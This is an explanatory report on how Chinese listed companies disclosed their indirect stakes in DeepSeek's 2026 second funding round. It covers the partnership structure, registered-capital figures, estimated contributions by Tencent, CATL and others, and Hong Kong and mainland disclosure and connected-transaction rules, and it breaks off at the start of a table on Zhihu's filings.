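# Chinese listed companies' disclosures of their stakes in DeepSeek's second funding round

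## What was DeepSeek's second round, and how were the stakes held?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou, known for large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that it releases openly. In autumn 2026 it raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion, from outside investors. DeepSeek, a private company, published nothing about the terms. Some of the money came from companies listed in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Hong Kong, which often have to tell their shareholders what they have bought. Nearly everything outsiders know about the deal comes from those announcements, China's public company register and many anonymous briefings to journalists.

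DeepSeek's second funding round had the same structure as its first. The company was founded in July 2023 and, according to the US technology news site The Information, ran entirely on the personal wealth of its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, until spring 2026. In June 2026 it closed a first round of about 51 billion yuan, of which Liang supplied some 20 billion. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that only a state-backed AI fund bought DeepSeek shares directly. Other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and received no voting rights.

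### How 50 billion yuan became 105.5 billion

The second round began within weeks of the first. On 14 July The Information reported that DeepSeek wanted to raise another 50 billion yuan. DeepSeek suspended the round later that month and told some investors on its waiting list that signing was on hold, according to *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026), which cited the business magazine Caijing. By early August DeepSeek had restarted the round with the same target and a valuation of around 500 billion yuan before the new money.

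Caijing's sources expected signatures in late August, but the process continued into October and the target grew. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from 6 October of commitments of at least 80 billion yuan, with signed term sheets (outline agreements) pointing towards 100 billion.

Most accounts attribute the increase to investor demand. 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that DeepSeek also wanted more money, because the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan over the four months of the round, and because it wanted reserves in case the AI boom turned. These explanations are compatible, since investor demand allowed DeepSeek to raise the extra money it wanted.

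The round's completion date is unclear. The Information reported on 22 October that DeepSeek had finished the round at about $15 billion. The same day, a market source told the Shanghai Securities News that it might close "in the coming days", according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). Securities Times reporters then confirmed the story with several investors, according to 证券时报's *确认！多家A股公司参与DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资* (2026).

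The Information also reported the size of the round, putting it on 30 October at 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), an account of the same reporting, gives a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, which is the value of the whole company at the price of the round, including the new cash. The Securities Times, citing people with knowledge of the deal, later gave a size of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan and the same valuation. The exact match may reflect two reliable sources or a single shared one.

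The Information also reported that state investors supplied about 27% of the money raised in the second round, compared with 2% in the first. The 27% works out to about 28 billion yuan, or a stake of between 4% and 5% in DeepSeek. The 2% works out to about 1 billion yuan, roughly what the state AI fund alone paid in June.

### Investor, platform, company

The state AI fund is the only outside investor in the second round that appears in DeepSeek's list of shareholders. The others hold their stakes through Hangzhou Chengyan (the platform), a limited partnership formed in August 2026.

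In a limited partnership, the limited partners put in money but do not manage it, while a general partner manages and controls the partnership and may put in almost nothing. The platform's general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, has 0.0001% of the contributions and all of the management. In *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, written for the business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reported that Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, which keeps control with the founder.

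An investor such as Tencent therefore holds its stake indirectly, through a subsidiary that is a limited partner in the platform, which owns shares in DeepSeek. Many listed companies are one step further removed. They are limited partners in a fund run by a venture capital firm, and that fund is the limited partner in the platform. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, found that some industrial companies had to join a manager's fund first even after they had won a place in the round. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules kept it from entering such a structure.

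With layers like these, a percentage means little until one knows what it is a percentage of. An invented example helps. Suppose a company raises 20 million yuan at a post-money valuation of 100 million, so that the new investors together own 20% of it, and suppose they all hold through one platform. A fund supplied 5 million of the 20 million and so has 25% of the platform. A listed toymaker supplied 1 million of the fund's 5 million and has 20% of the fund. The toymaker's look-through stake is the product of the three layers:

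20% × 25% × 20% = 1%

At the price of the round, 1% of the company is worth 1 million yuan, the amount the toymaker put in, though fund fees would slightly reduce the value of its stake. The toymaker is a limited partner in the fund and the fund is a limited partner in the platform, so the toymaker manages neither. It could truthfully announce that it owns 20% of a fund that has invested in the company, and a careless reader might think its stake in the company is much larger than 1%.

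The real chain of holdings became public in November. The official register dates the change in the platform's membership to 17 November, according to 中新经纬's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026), and the press reported it two days later. Liang left as a direct partner and 31 new partners joined, making 32 with Hangzhou Chengce. Three of the 31 are funds connected with the battery maker CATL. Counting them as one investor reduces the 31 to 29, in line with The Information's "nearly 30".

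DeepSeek's own entry changed at about the same time. Its registered capital, the nominal capital on record for a company, rose by 21.1%, from 16.447 to 19.919 million yuan, and the platform joined the list of shareholders. 东方财富网's *千亿融资落定！DeepSeek完成工商变更* (2026) has the full list after the change:

| Shareholder of DeepSeek | Stake |
|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.7020% |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.6041% |
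| Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round platform | 17.2650% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round platform | 7.0364% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.3925% |

The platform accounts for 3,438,974 yuan of the 3,471,211 yuan increase in DeepSeek's registered capital. The other 32,237 yuan must have gone to someone else, probably the state AI fund, which holds its shares directly and, according to The Information, put in another 1 billion yuan. This is an inference from the figures, and press coverage of the change does not mention it.

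### Why 3.44 billion yuan is not the sum raised

When the 31 partners joined, the platform's recorded contributions rose from 6,000 yuan to about 3.44 billion yuan. That total is about 3% of the reported size of the round, so it is not a reliable measure of the money that came in.

Registered capital is a way of counting shares and shows very little about what investors paid for them. Whatever they pay above the nominal amount goes into the company's reserves, which the register does not show. According to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), DeepSeek's registered capital was 1 million yuan in 2023 and still only 16.447 million in August 2026, after a first round of about 51 billion yuan.

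The 16 million yuan figure is plainly not the price of DeepSeek, and the platform's 3.44 billion yuan is not the cash raised, although it is large enough to be mistaken for it. The games company Perfect World announced in an exchange filing in October that Lisi Xingshen, a fund in which it is a limited partner, had finished raising 7.52 billion yuan. The Securities Times identified the fund as a channel into DeepSeek. The register shows the fund holding 7.174% of the platform, which would be about 247 million yuan if the 3.44 billion were the cash raised. But this fund, one of the platform's 32 partners, had by itself raised more than twice the 3.44 billion.

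The platform's recorded contributions of 3,438,979,000 yuan seem to come from a formula. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) gives the platform's holding of DeepSeek's registered capital as 3,438,974 yuan. Multiplying that by 1,000 and adding the general partner's original 5,000 yuan (83.33% of 6,000 yuan) gives exactly the recorded total. Whoever drew up the papers apparently assigned the outside investors 1,000 yuan of contributions in the platform for every yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital it holds. If so, the partners' percentages are informative, but the total is only a bookkeeping figure.

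### What each kind of evidence can show

An exchange filing is the best evidence for the investor's own side of the deal, because a listed company answers to the exchange for the filing's accuracy. It can show how much the company committed, through which fund and on what terms. But it covers only one investor's stake, and can be vague about it. When the question-and-answer site Zhihu announced its indirect holding on 23 November, it said its fund held a "low single-digit" percentage of DeepSeek, according to 金融界's *知乎宣布间接投资DeepSeek，股价应声大涨10%* (2026).

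Filings occasionally include information about DeepSeek itself. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) took the first round's post-money valuation, more than 350 billion yuan, from a July filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker whose subsidiary had invested indirectly. The filing deserves more weight than conflicting press figures for the same valuation, which range from about 330 billion yuan to the Securities Times's 500 billion.

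The register is an official record of exact names, percentages and dates, but it doesn't include prices or private agreements between the parties. Most journalists read it through Qichacha or Tianyancha, commercial services that republish it. A patient reader can also trace ownership from the platform to a fund and from the fund to its own partners, which is how 杨's newspaper found 13 listed companies behind Lisi Xingshen. Some investors appear under less familiar names, with Tencent listed as Shanghai Hengxiu Commercial Management and the social network Xiaohongshu as Xingyin Information Technology.

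Press reports are therefore the only direct source for the size of the round, its valuation and the state's share, and they nearly always rely on unnamed people. They are weaker evidence, but they can be checked. The Information wrote on 30 October that Tencent and CATL had each invested 10 billion yuan. Three weeks later, the register showed that Tencent's subsidiary held 9.5653% of the platform and that CATL's three funds together held the same share. The equal stakes suggest that The Information's sources had seen the allocations, though they do not prove the 10 billion yuan figure.

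DeepSeek has issued no statement that would settle the amounts. The company did not reply to Bloomberg in early October, during a public holiday, and did not comment when the Global Times asked on 22 October. 刘 reported on 19 November that it had still not responded on the amount or the details. The next day, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) also reported that DeepSeek had disclosed neither. On 24 November, after Zhihu's announcement, 金融界 still relied on the Securities Times's unnamed sources for the size of the round.

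## Which listed companies invested, and what does the 9.5 trillion yuan figure measure?

Twelve listed companies reportedly invested directly in the second round. The 9.5 trillion yuan figure is their approximate combined market value, which is about fifteen times DeepSeek's reported valuation and about 175 times the roughly 54 billion yuan they appear to have invested.

The date of the 9.5 trillion yuan estimate, the companies it covers and its definition of "direct" are unconfirmed. The business register suggests a possible list of twelve listed companies that are partners in the platform, either themselves or through a subsidiary, an affiliate or a fund run by their group. These are not the same twelve listed companies reported to be behind a fund connected with the Hengdian group. The list also excludes Zhihu because it invested through a private equity fund.

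The percentages below come from the register, as 刘 reported them. The yuan amounts are estimates, scaled from the 10 billion yuan that Tencent reportedly paid.

| Listed company | Investing entity | Share of the platform | Approximate amount (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (internet) | Shanghai Hengxiu Commercial Management | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
| CATL (batteries) | Three funds: Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan, Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan, Fujian Shidai Zeyuan | 9.5653% | 10.0 |
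| China Mobile (telecoms) | China Mobile Investment Holdings | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities (brokerage) | CITIC Securities Investment | 7.6522% | 8.0 |
| Meituan (food delivery) | An entity connected with Meituan Longzhu, its investment arm | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| China Telecom (telecoms) | China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Midea (home appliances) | Midea Investment | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Luxshare (electronics manufacturing) | Lizhen Precision | 2.77% | 2.9 |
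| NetEase (games) | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | 2.39% | 2.5 |
| Trip.com (travel) | Shanghai Kehui Venture Capital | 1.43% | 1.5 |
| GigaDevice (chips) | GigaDevice | 1.43% | 1.5 |
| Geely (cars) | Geely Industrial Investment | 0.96% | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **about 52.0%** | **about 54.4** |

On these figures, the twelve supplied slightly more than half of the round. Most of the rest came from venture capital and private equity funds, with smaller amounts from unlisted companies such as the phone maker vivo. The platform owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so the twelve together acquired an indirect stake of about 9% in this round.

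### How a share of the platform becomes a sum in yuan

If every partner in the platform bought in at the same price, a single known payment is enough to work out all the others. Tencent's is the best candidate. The Information put it at 10 billion yuan, and 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, gives the same amount, citing the business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. The sum for the whole platform is then:

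10 billion ÷ 9.5653% = 104.5 billion yuan

Each percentage point of the platform therefore cost about 1.045 billion yuan. At that rate, China Mobile and CITIC Securities each paid almost exactly 8.00 billion, the venture capital firm Monolith paid 7.50 billion for the 7.174% held by its fund Lisi Xingshen, and the private equity firm Boyu paid 3.5 billion for its 3.35%. Investors tend to commit round sums, so these results are some evidence that the rate is right. According to 智东西, The Information had reported the same amounts for Monolith and Boyu three weeks before the register changed.

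The platform's 104.5 billion yuan is about 1 billion short of the reported 105.5 billion for the whole round. The 1 billion yuan that the state AI fund reportedly invested directly would account for the difference.

The register lists 32,237 yuan of new registered capital that probably went to the state fund, equal to 0.937% of what the platform holds. If the fund paid the same price as the platform, it paid 0.937% of 104.5 billion yuan, or 980 million. 郑 also puts the fund's first-round contribution at about 980 million, and The Information reported that the fund invested the same amount in both rounds. The "1 billion" is therefore probably 980 million, rounded up. Adding it to the platform's investment gives 105.52 billion yuan, which matches the reported total.

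The fund's whole stake of 0.3925% would be the wrong number for this test because it includes shares from the first round. At the second round's price, the whole stake would be worth around 2.4 billion yuan, far more than the gap.

The register confirms only the proportions between the amounts reported in the press, not the amounts themselves. If every amount were a tenth too high, the percentages would still match. Perfect World's exchange filing offers an independent check, because the 7.52 billion yuan that Lisi Xingshen raised is just enough to cover its estimated contribution of 7.50 billion. If the platform had taken in 120 billion, the fund would have owed 8.6 billion, more than it had. A much smaller total is harder to rule out, but it would mean that a fund raised for this deal had left much of its money unspent.

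### What "direct" hides

All twelve companies hold their DeepSeek stakes through the platform, so none is strictly a direct investor. "Direct" can only mean that a company, or an entity connected with it, is a partner in the platform rather than just an investor in one of the partners.

That connection is much closer in some cases than in others. In 刘's account of the register, only China Telecom and GigaDevice appear under their own names. Trip.com controls its vehicle through contracts rather than share ownership, an arrangement Chinese companies call contractual control. 刘 describes Lizhen Precision as part of the Luxshare "system", so it is unclear how much of the money came from the listed company.

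Geely is the most doubtful name on the list. Yicai Global identifies the investor as Geely Holding Group, the private parent of the listed carmaker Geely Automobile. An account on 东方财富网 of The Information's investor list instead gives the listed company's name and stock code. If the parent supplied the money, the listed company has no stake through this investment, and the list drops to eleven names.

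CATL shows how much of a "direct" investment can be other people's money. The Information's figure of 10 billion yuan covers CATL and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun, without a split between them. All of it went through three funds, and those funds have further investors. 上海证券报's *合计2.5万亿市值！4家A股巨头，要搞投资* (2026) describes one of them, Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan, on the basis of company announcements in September (上海证券报 is the Shanghai Securities News). A CATL investment platform called Puquan Capital manages the fund, which has commitments of about 4.9 billion yuan:

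| Investor in Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan | Commitment (million yuan) | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Zijin Mining | 1,000 | 20.41% |
| Runze Technology (data centres) | 1,000 | 20.41% |
| CATL, through an affiliate | 500 | 10.20% |
| Lens Technology (glass for phones) | 200 | 4.08% |
| A company controlled by Chen Jinghe, Zijin's former chairman | 200 | about 4.1% |

The remaining 2 billion yuan or so came from other partners. CATL supplied about a tenth of the fund's money, but the fund's whole stake is counted as CATL's. Zijin committed twice as much as CATL to the same fund but does not appear on a list of direct investors. The fund's stated targets are artificial intelligence, robotics and other new technology, so it may not have put all its money into DeepSeek. If it did, outsiders supplied about 4.4 billion of the 10 billion yuan attributed to CATL, not counting Zeng's money or any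 outside money in the other two funds.

An indirect investor can have more at stake in DeepSeek than a direct one. Century Huatong, a listed games company, invested indirectly by committing 650 million yuan to a fund run by the venture capital firm Shixiang, according to 证券时报. The investment bank CICC, listed in Shanghai and Hong Kong, is a direct investor with two vehicles among the platform's partners, but their combined share is worth less, about 505 million yuan at Tencent's rate.

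The count of twelve companies could reasonably be anywhere from eleven to fifteen, depending on how one treats funds and parent companies. CICC meets the same test as CITIC Securities and would make a thirteenth. The listed insurer China Life could also be counted. 上海证券报 found that a fund connected with its private equity business holds 4.78% of the platform, or about 5 billion yuan, which is more than any one of CATL's three funds holds. The chipmaker SMIC could be counted too, since a venture capital firm associated with it is behind one of the partners.

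### The nine brokerages

A separate count covers only securities firms. 上海证券报's *出资超95亿元！至少9家券商参投DeepSeek* (2026) found at least nine with a combined 9.0234% share of the platform, and estimated their investment at 9.52 billion yuan. The newspaper multiplied that share by the full 105.5 billion yuan, which includes the state AI fund's money, but that money did not pass through the platform. Excluding it leaves a base of 104.5 billion yuan and reduces the brokerages' total to about 9.43 billion.

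The difference is less than 1%, but the newspaper's method gives an impossible result for Lisi Xingshen. The fund would have paid 7.57 billion yuan, about 50 million yuan more than it had raised.

CITIC Securities alone accounts for 8 billion of the brokerages' 9.43 billion yuan. As it is also one of the twelve, adding the two totals together would count its money twice. The other eight firms share about 1.4 billion, and 东方财富网's *9家券商入局DeepSeek，中信证券成行业最大“赢家* (2026) sets out how they came in:

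- CICC is a partner in the platform through its two vehicles.
- Guoyuan Securities, Orient Securities, Zheshang Securities and Huafu Securities invested in Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1, a fund run by a firm connected with GigaDevice.
- Caitong Securities went through Monolith, and Shenwan Hongyuan through a fund called Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui.
- CSC Financial, known in Chinese as 中信建投, put its money into Fujian Shidai Zeyuan, which is one of CATL's three funds.

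CATL's 10 billion yuan in the table of twelve therefore already includes CSC's contribution, which is a second overlap. It does not include the money from Guoyuan and the three other firms in the Shixi fund. That fund holds about 3.35% of the platform, separate from the 1.43% that GigaDevice holds in its own name.

The press figures also probably overstate CICC's investment. According to 智东西, The Information listed CICC among state-backed institutions that had each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The register shows China Mobile and CITIC Securities at 8 billion each, the top of that range, but CICC at only half a billion, well below the bottom. CICC may have money in other funds that nobody has traced, or the range may have been a loose description.

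The reported figure for the state's overall share is more consistent with the individual contributions. China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom, CICC, the fund connected with China Life and the state AI fund together contributed about 25.5 billion yuan, while the reported 27% of the round would be 28.5 billion. State-owned SMIC, whose contribution The Information did not give, could account for some of the 3 billion difference.

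### 9.5 trillion yuan of investors, 54 billion yuan of investment

A company's market value is the total price of all its shares. Tencent's, for example, covers its games, its advertising, the messaging app WeChat and everything else it owns. Adding up the twelve investors' market values shows how big the companies are, and the total doesn't depend on how much each one invested in DeepSeek.

The twelve companies invested about 54.4 billion yuan, or 0.57% of their combined market value of 9.5 trillion yuan. If DeepSeek became worthless, the loss on this round would reduce that combined value by about 0.6%, and a doubling of DeepSeek's value would raise it by about the same amount.

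Tencent is an even clearer case. IT之家's *长鑫科技赶超腾讯，成为中国市值最高上市公司* (2026) put Tencent's market value on 13 August at HK$4.01 trillion, or about 3.45 trillion yuan. Tencent's second-round investment of 10 billion yuan is 0.29% of that. It put the same amount into the first round, so its total investment in DeepSeek is around 0.6% of its August value. Some smaller companies on the list may well be more exposed relative to their size, which an average over the group would not show.

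At the August figure, Tencent alone would account for more than a third of the 9.5 trillion yuan, so the total depends heavily on a few companies. The article mainly reported that the memory-chip maker CXMT had just overtaken Tencent as China's most valuable listed company, at 3.54 trillion yuan. The Information named CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors in DeepSeek's second round. CXMT is missing from the table above because 刘's account of the platform's partners mentions no CXMT vehicle. If one were found among the partners, the combined market value could rise by more than a third, even if CXMT had invested very little.

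The investors' size may still matter to DeepSeek for reasons other than money. One investor told 证券时报 that DeepSeek had required every prospective backer to explain in writing what data and business cooperation it could offer. A telecoms operator with millions of corporate customers, or an appliance maker with devices in people's homes, has more of this to offer than a financial fund with the same 3 billion yuan. But market value is a poor measure of this too, since it does not show whether a company and DeepSeek have agreed to cooperate.

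The most useful figures for shareholders in the twelve companies are in the right-hand column of the table, and most of them come from the register and a press report. Companies may not have to announce a purchase worth a fraction of a percent of their own value.

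## When must a listed company announce a stake like this?

A listed company must announce an investment that is large relative to its own size. It may also have to announce a small one if a director or other insider takes part, or if the news would probably move its share price. The mainland exchanges have further rules for companies that invest alongside professional fund managers. Those rules probably explain why companies published detailed filings for some of the smallest stakes in DeepSeek.

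Whether a listed company must announce an ordinary purchase depends on the size of the purchase relative to the investor. Tencent could put 10 billion yuan into DeepSeek and stay well below Hong Kong's lowest size threshold, while Zhihu needed its shareholders' approval to put 1.5 billion yuan into a fund.

### Hong Kong's size tests

Chapter 14 of the Hong Kong Listing Rules sorts purchases and sales into classes by size. HKEX, the company that runs the exchange, sets out five ratios in an edition of the rules from about 2023. Each compares the deal with the listed company:

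- **Assets:** the total assets involved in the deal, divided by the company's total assets.
- **Profits:** the pre-tax profit attributable to those assets, divided by the company's own.
- **Revenue:** the same comparison for revenue.
- **Consideration:** the price paid, divided by the company's market value, which is averaged over the five business days before the deal.
- **Equity capital:** the new shares issued as payment, divided by the shares already in issue. This one applies only if the company pays in shares.

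The highest ratio decides the class. For purchases, the classes are:

| Highest ratio | Class |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, unless the company pays partly in new listed shares (a "share transaction") |
| 5% to below 25% | Discloseable transaction |
| 25% to below 100% | Major transaction |
| 100% or more | Very substantial acquisition |

Charltons' *Responsibilities of HKEX Listco Directors*, a Hong Kong law firm's guide from 2020, has the same thresholds.

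A discloseable transaction needs an announcement. A major transaction also needs shareholders' approval and a circular, a document explaining the deal to them. Shareholders must receive the circular no later than the notice of the meeting where they will vote. If the directors learn something important afterwards, they must publish it at least ten business days before the vote, and the chair must adjourn the meeting if that is needed to allow the ten days.

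Every announcement and circular under Chapter 14 carries a disclaimer that the exchange accepts no responsibility for the contents. A filing is therefore the company's own account of a deal.

Several provisions make it hard for a company to make a deal look smaller than it is. Subsidiaries generally count as part of the listed company, so Tencent could not avoid the tests by investing through one. The exchange can also add together deals that a company completes within 12 months, particularly if they involve shares in the same business, so it could treat Tencent's two investments in DeepSeek as a single purchase of 20 billion yuan. In a joint venture, the company's whole capital commitment counts, including money it has not yet paid.

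Banks, insurers and securities firms are exempt when they buy securities in the ordinary course of business. The exemption does not cover securities firms that invest their own money as a significant part of their business. CITIC Securities, which put an estimated 8 billion yuan into the round, therefore could not assume its purchase was exempt just because it is a broker.

The tests cover purchases by the listed company and its subsidiaries. A limited partner buys an interest in a fund, and the fund then makes its own investments. On a plain reading of the rules, a company that joins an independent fund has to apply the tests to its commitment to the fund, but not to each investment the fund makes.

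### Tencent, Zhihu and Korrun on the same scale

The consideration test is the easiest for outsiders to apply because it uses only the price and the investor's market value. The table shows the market value at which each investment would reach a threshold. It includes Korrun only for comparison, since Korrun is listed in Shenzhen and Hong Kong's rules do not apply to it.

| Investor | Amount (billion yuan) | Reaches 5% if the investor is worth no more than | Reaches 25% if the investor is worth no more than |
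|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, second round | 10 | 200 billion yuan | 40 billion yuan |
| Zhihu, commitment to a fund | 1.5 | 30 billion yuan | 6 billion yuan |
| Korrun, first round | 0.04 | 800 million yuan | 160 million yuan |

Tencent's 10 billion yuan investment was 0.29% of its August market value, or about 0.6% with the first round included. At that market value, the 5% disclosure threshold was 172.5 billion yuan, far more than the whole round. The correct calculation would use Tencent's share price just before it signed, but for 10 billion yuan to reach 5%, the company would have had to be worth about 94% less than in August.

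The other ratios give the same result, even though DeepSeek does not publish accounts. Under the rules, a company buying a minority stake multiplies the target's assets, profit and revenue by the percentage bought. Tencent's share of the platform gives it a look-through stake of about 1.65% from this round. For 1.65% of DeepSeek's assets, profit or revenue to equal 5% of Tencent's, DeepSeek's figure would have to be about three times Tencent's.

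For a company of Zhihu's size, 1.5 billion yuan is a large commitment. According to 金融界's *知乎-W(02390)拟出资15亿元认购基金有限合伙权益* (2026), a Zhihu subsidiary signed up to the fund on 4 September, subject to shareholder approval. The commitment needed that approval whatever the fund eventually bought. At least one ratio must have been 25% or higher, unless the vote was needed for some other reason, such as an insider's involvement.

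Korrun's filing is unusual because the size of its investment probably doesn't explain it. Korrun invested 40 million yuan, while Tencent invested 250 times as much, and Korrun told shareholders that the investment would have no major effect on its results. It still announced the amount, the fund and a look-through stake of 0.0114%, as 钛媒体's *开润股份：子公司间接投资DeepSeek，穿透持股比例为0.0114%* (2026) reported.

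Like Tencent, the other large investors put in less than 5% of what they are worth, on these amounts estimated from the register. China Mobile's 8 billion yuan would reach 5% only if the company were worth 160 billion or less. The limit is 60 billion for Midea, which invested 3 billion, and 200 billion for CATL, to which 10 billion is attributed. All three companies are worth far more.

It is unconfirmed whether Tencent, CATL, China Mobile or Midea filed anything about the second round. Filing nothing would not in itself suggest a breach, since the general size tests probably did not require an announcement.

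### Small deals that could move the share price

A Hong Kong company can have to disclose a deal that is too small for Chapter 14 if the deal is inside information. The law firm Charltons traces this duty to Part XIVA of the Securities and Futures Ordinance, which applies alongside the exchange's rules. Since 2013 the Listing Rules have used the Ordinance's definition of inside information, according to HKEX's *Main Board Listing Rule Amendments*. Broadly, inside information is specific information about a company that people who trade its shares do not generally know, and that would probably materially affect the share price if they did.

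A 2021 Hong Kong prospectus summarizes the two parts of the exchange's own rule, 13.09. A company that has to disclose inside information under the statute must announce it through the exchange at the same time. Separately, if the exchange believes that there is or may be a false market in the shares, the company must consult the exchange and, as soon as reasonably practicable, publish whatever is needed to correct this. A company that asks the securities regulator, the SFC, to waive the statutory duty must send the exchange a copy of the request.

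According to HKEX's *Chapter 13 Equity Securities Continuing Obligations*, the main purpose of such duties is a fair and orderly market in which all users have "simultaneous access to the same information". Under these duties, the size of the investment matters only through its effect on the share price. That effect is likely to be small for Tencent because DeepSeek accounts for so little of its value.

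The judgement is harder for a small company. Korrun's stake was tiny, but its shares rose so sharply around the announcement that Shenzhen's rules on unusual trading required a further notice. A stake can be trivial in the accounts and still excite investors. But directors have to estimate the effect on the share price in advance, so a later jump does not prove that they were wrong to think the news unimportant.

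Zhihu called its announcement of 23 November voluntary. A voluntary announcement is not one of the classes in Chapter 14, and the label presents the filing as one that no specific rule required. That is plausible, since Zhihu had already asked shareholders to approve its commitment to the fund, and the fund made the later investment. But the label is the company's own view of its duties and does not settle whether the news was also inside information.

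### Why a 40-million-yuan stake needed a filing on the mainland

The mainland exchanges' general size tests have long worked much like Hong Kong's. Traditionally, a company has had to announce a deal that reaches 10% of measures such as total assets, net assets, revenue and profit, and hold a shareholder vote if it reaches 50%. Very small deals are exempt if they fall below minimum sums. The current thresholds may differ, because the exchanges revise their rules often. The Shenzhen exchange's February 2023 edition (深圳证券交易所, 2023) was the thirteenth revision since 1998, and the exchange has since replaced it.

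Under the 10% threshold, Korrun would have to announce its 40 million yuan investment only if the relevant figure in its accounts were 400 million yuan or less. The title of its July filing better explains why it made an announcement. Korrun called the filing a progress announcement on a subsidiary's "joint investment with a professional investment institution", a category with its own disclosure rules. The institution was the manager of the venture capital fund that invested Korrun's money in DeepSeek's first round.

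Shenzhen's rule on such investments probably applies whatever the amount, although its current wording is unconfirmed. Korrun's filing supports this reading, because the company disclosed its stake even though it described it as purely financial and of no major consequence. However, a cautious company might have filed without being required to. Such a rule makes sense because a partnership with a well-known fund can attract speculators or hide a conflict of interest, even when the sum is small.

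If the rule does work this way, a company's duty to announce its stake in DeepSeek can depend more on how it invested than on how much. A Shenzhen-listed company that puts 40 million yuan into an outside manager's fund would have to file. Midea, also listed in Shenzhen, invested an estimated 3 billion yuan through Midea Investment, which joined the platform directly rather than through an outside fund. Midea may therefore have had no equivalent duty, unless the exchange regards the platform's own manager as a professional investment institution. Shanghai's rule on joint investment may also apply to investments of any size, but this is unconfirmed.

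A company that must disclose a stake may still be allowed to withhold some details. According to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026), Korrun used an exemption procedure to withhold DeepSeek's assets, revenue and net profit as commercial secrets.

### Did CATL have to disclose its investment alongside its chairman?

The 10 billion yuan attributed to CATL also covers its chairman, Zeng Yuqun. Deals with insiders face much stricter rules than ordinary purchases, because an insider could use the company's money for personal benefit. CATL is listed in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, so it has to follow both exchanges' rules on such deals.

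On the mainland, a company's related parties include its directors and the businesses they control. 中山公用事业集团's *关联交易管理制度* (2025), an internal policy that the Shenzhen-listed utility based on the exchange's rules, defines them this way, and the equivalent policy at Shanghai-listed 天通控股, *关联交易决策制度* (2025), has a very similar definition. The exchanges give more detail in their guidelines on related-party transactions, Shanghai's No. 5 and Shenzhen's No. 7. 陕西省国际信托's *关联交易管理办法* (2025) lists the Shenzhen guideline among its sources.

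Zeng is therefore a related party of CATL. Mainland rules have traditionally counted joint investment with a related party as a related-party transaction. The usual disclosure thresholds are 300,000 yuan for a deal with an individual, and both 3 million yuan and 0.5% of the company's net assets for a deal with a business.

Hong Kong calls these people connected persons and their deals connected transactions. Any transaction between a listed company and one of its directors counts, including an agreement to form a joint venture or partnership. So does a transaction with a business in which the director holds 30% or more. If the terms are normal commercial ones, the size of the deal determines what the company must do:

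| Highest ratio, leaving out profits | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to below 5% | Announce the deal and report it in the annual report |
| 5% or more | Also send a circular and hold a vote, from which shareholders with a material interest must abstain |

The threshold for announcing a connected transaction is a fiftieth of the one for an ordinary purchase. Under the consideration test, a company worth 1 trillion yuan would have to announce a connected transaction of 1 billion yuan or more, compared with 50 billion for an ordinary purchase. The announcement would have to explain the insider's interest in the deal, so it could show how the 10 billion yuan was divided. Separate exemptions cover very small sums and insiders of subsidiaries.

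Whether CATL had this duty depends on where Zeng's money went. If Zeng and CATL were partners in the same fund, their agreement to invest together would probably be a connected transaction, subject to the exemptions. If they used separate funds and had no agreement with each other, the case for calling it a connected transaction is much weaker. How the two divided their money among the three CATL funds is unconfirmed.

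Under another Hong Kong rule, a listed company's purchase of a stake in a business from an outsider is a connected transaction if one of the company's directors holds 10% or more of that business. The rule also applies if a shareholder with 10% or more of the business is, or becomes through the deal, an associate of a director, such as a company in which the director holds 30% or more. The three CATL funds together hold 9.5653% of the platform, just under the 10% threshold, and Zeng's part must be smaller.

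The holding in DeepSeek itself is even smaller. The three funds' look-through stake from the second round is about 1.65%, and the entire first-round platform holds 7.04%. Even if CATL and Zeng owned all of that platform, which they do not, their combined stake across both rounds would be under 9%, so this rule probably did not apply.

Zijin Mining faced a similar question over one of those funds, Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan, because a company controlled by Zijin's former chairman, Chen Jinghe, invested in it too. Zijin is also listed in Hong Kong, where anyone who has been a director in the previous 12 months is still a connected person. If Chen had left the board within that period, Zijin would have had to treat the joint investment as a possible connected transaction.

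## What did Zhihu disclose, and when?

In September 2026, Zhihu announced that it would put 1.5 billion yuan into a private equity fund. The announcement, *Major Transaction Subscription of the Fund* (2026), stated that the fund's investment targets "have not yet been determined". Zhihu's shareholders then voted on the investment in the fund, and in November the company announced that the fund had bought a stake in DeepSeek.

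| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
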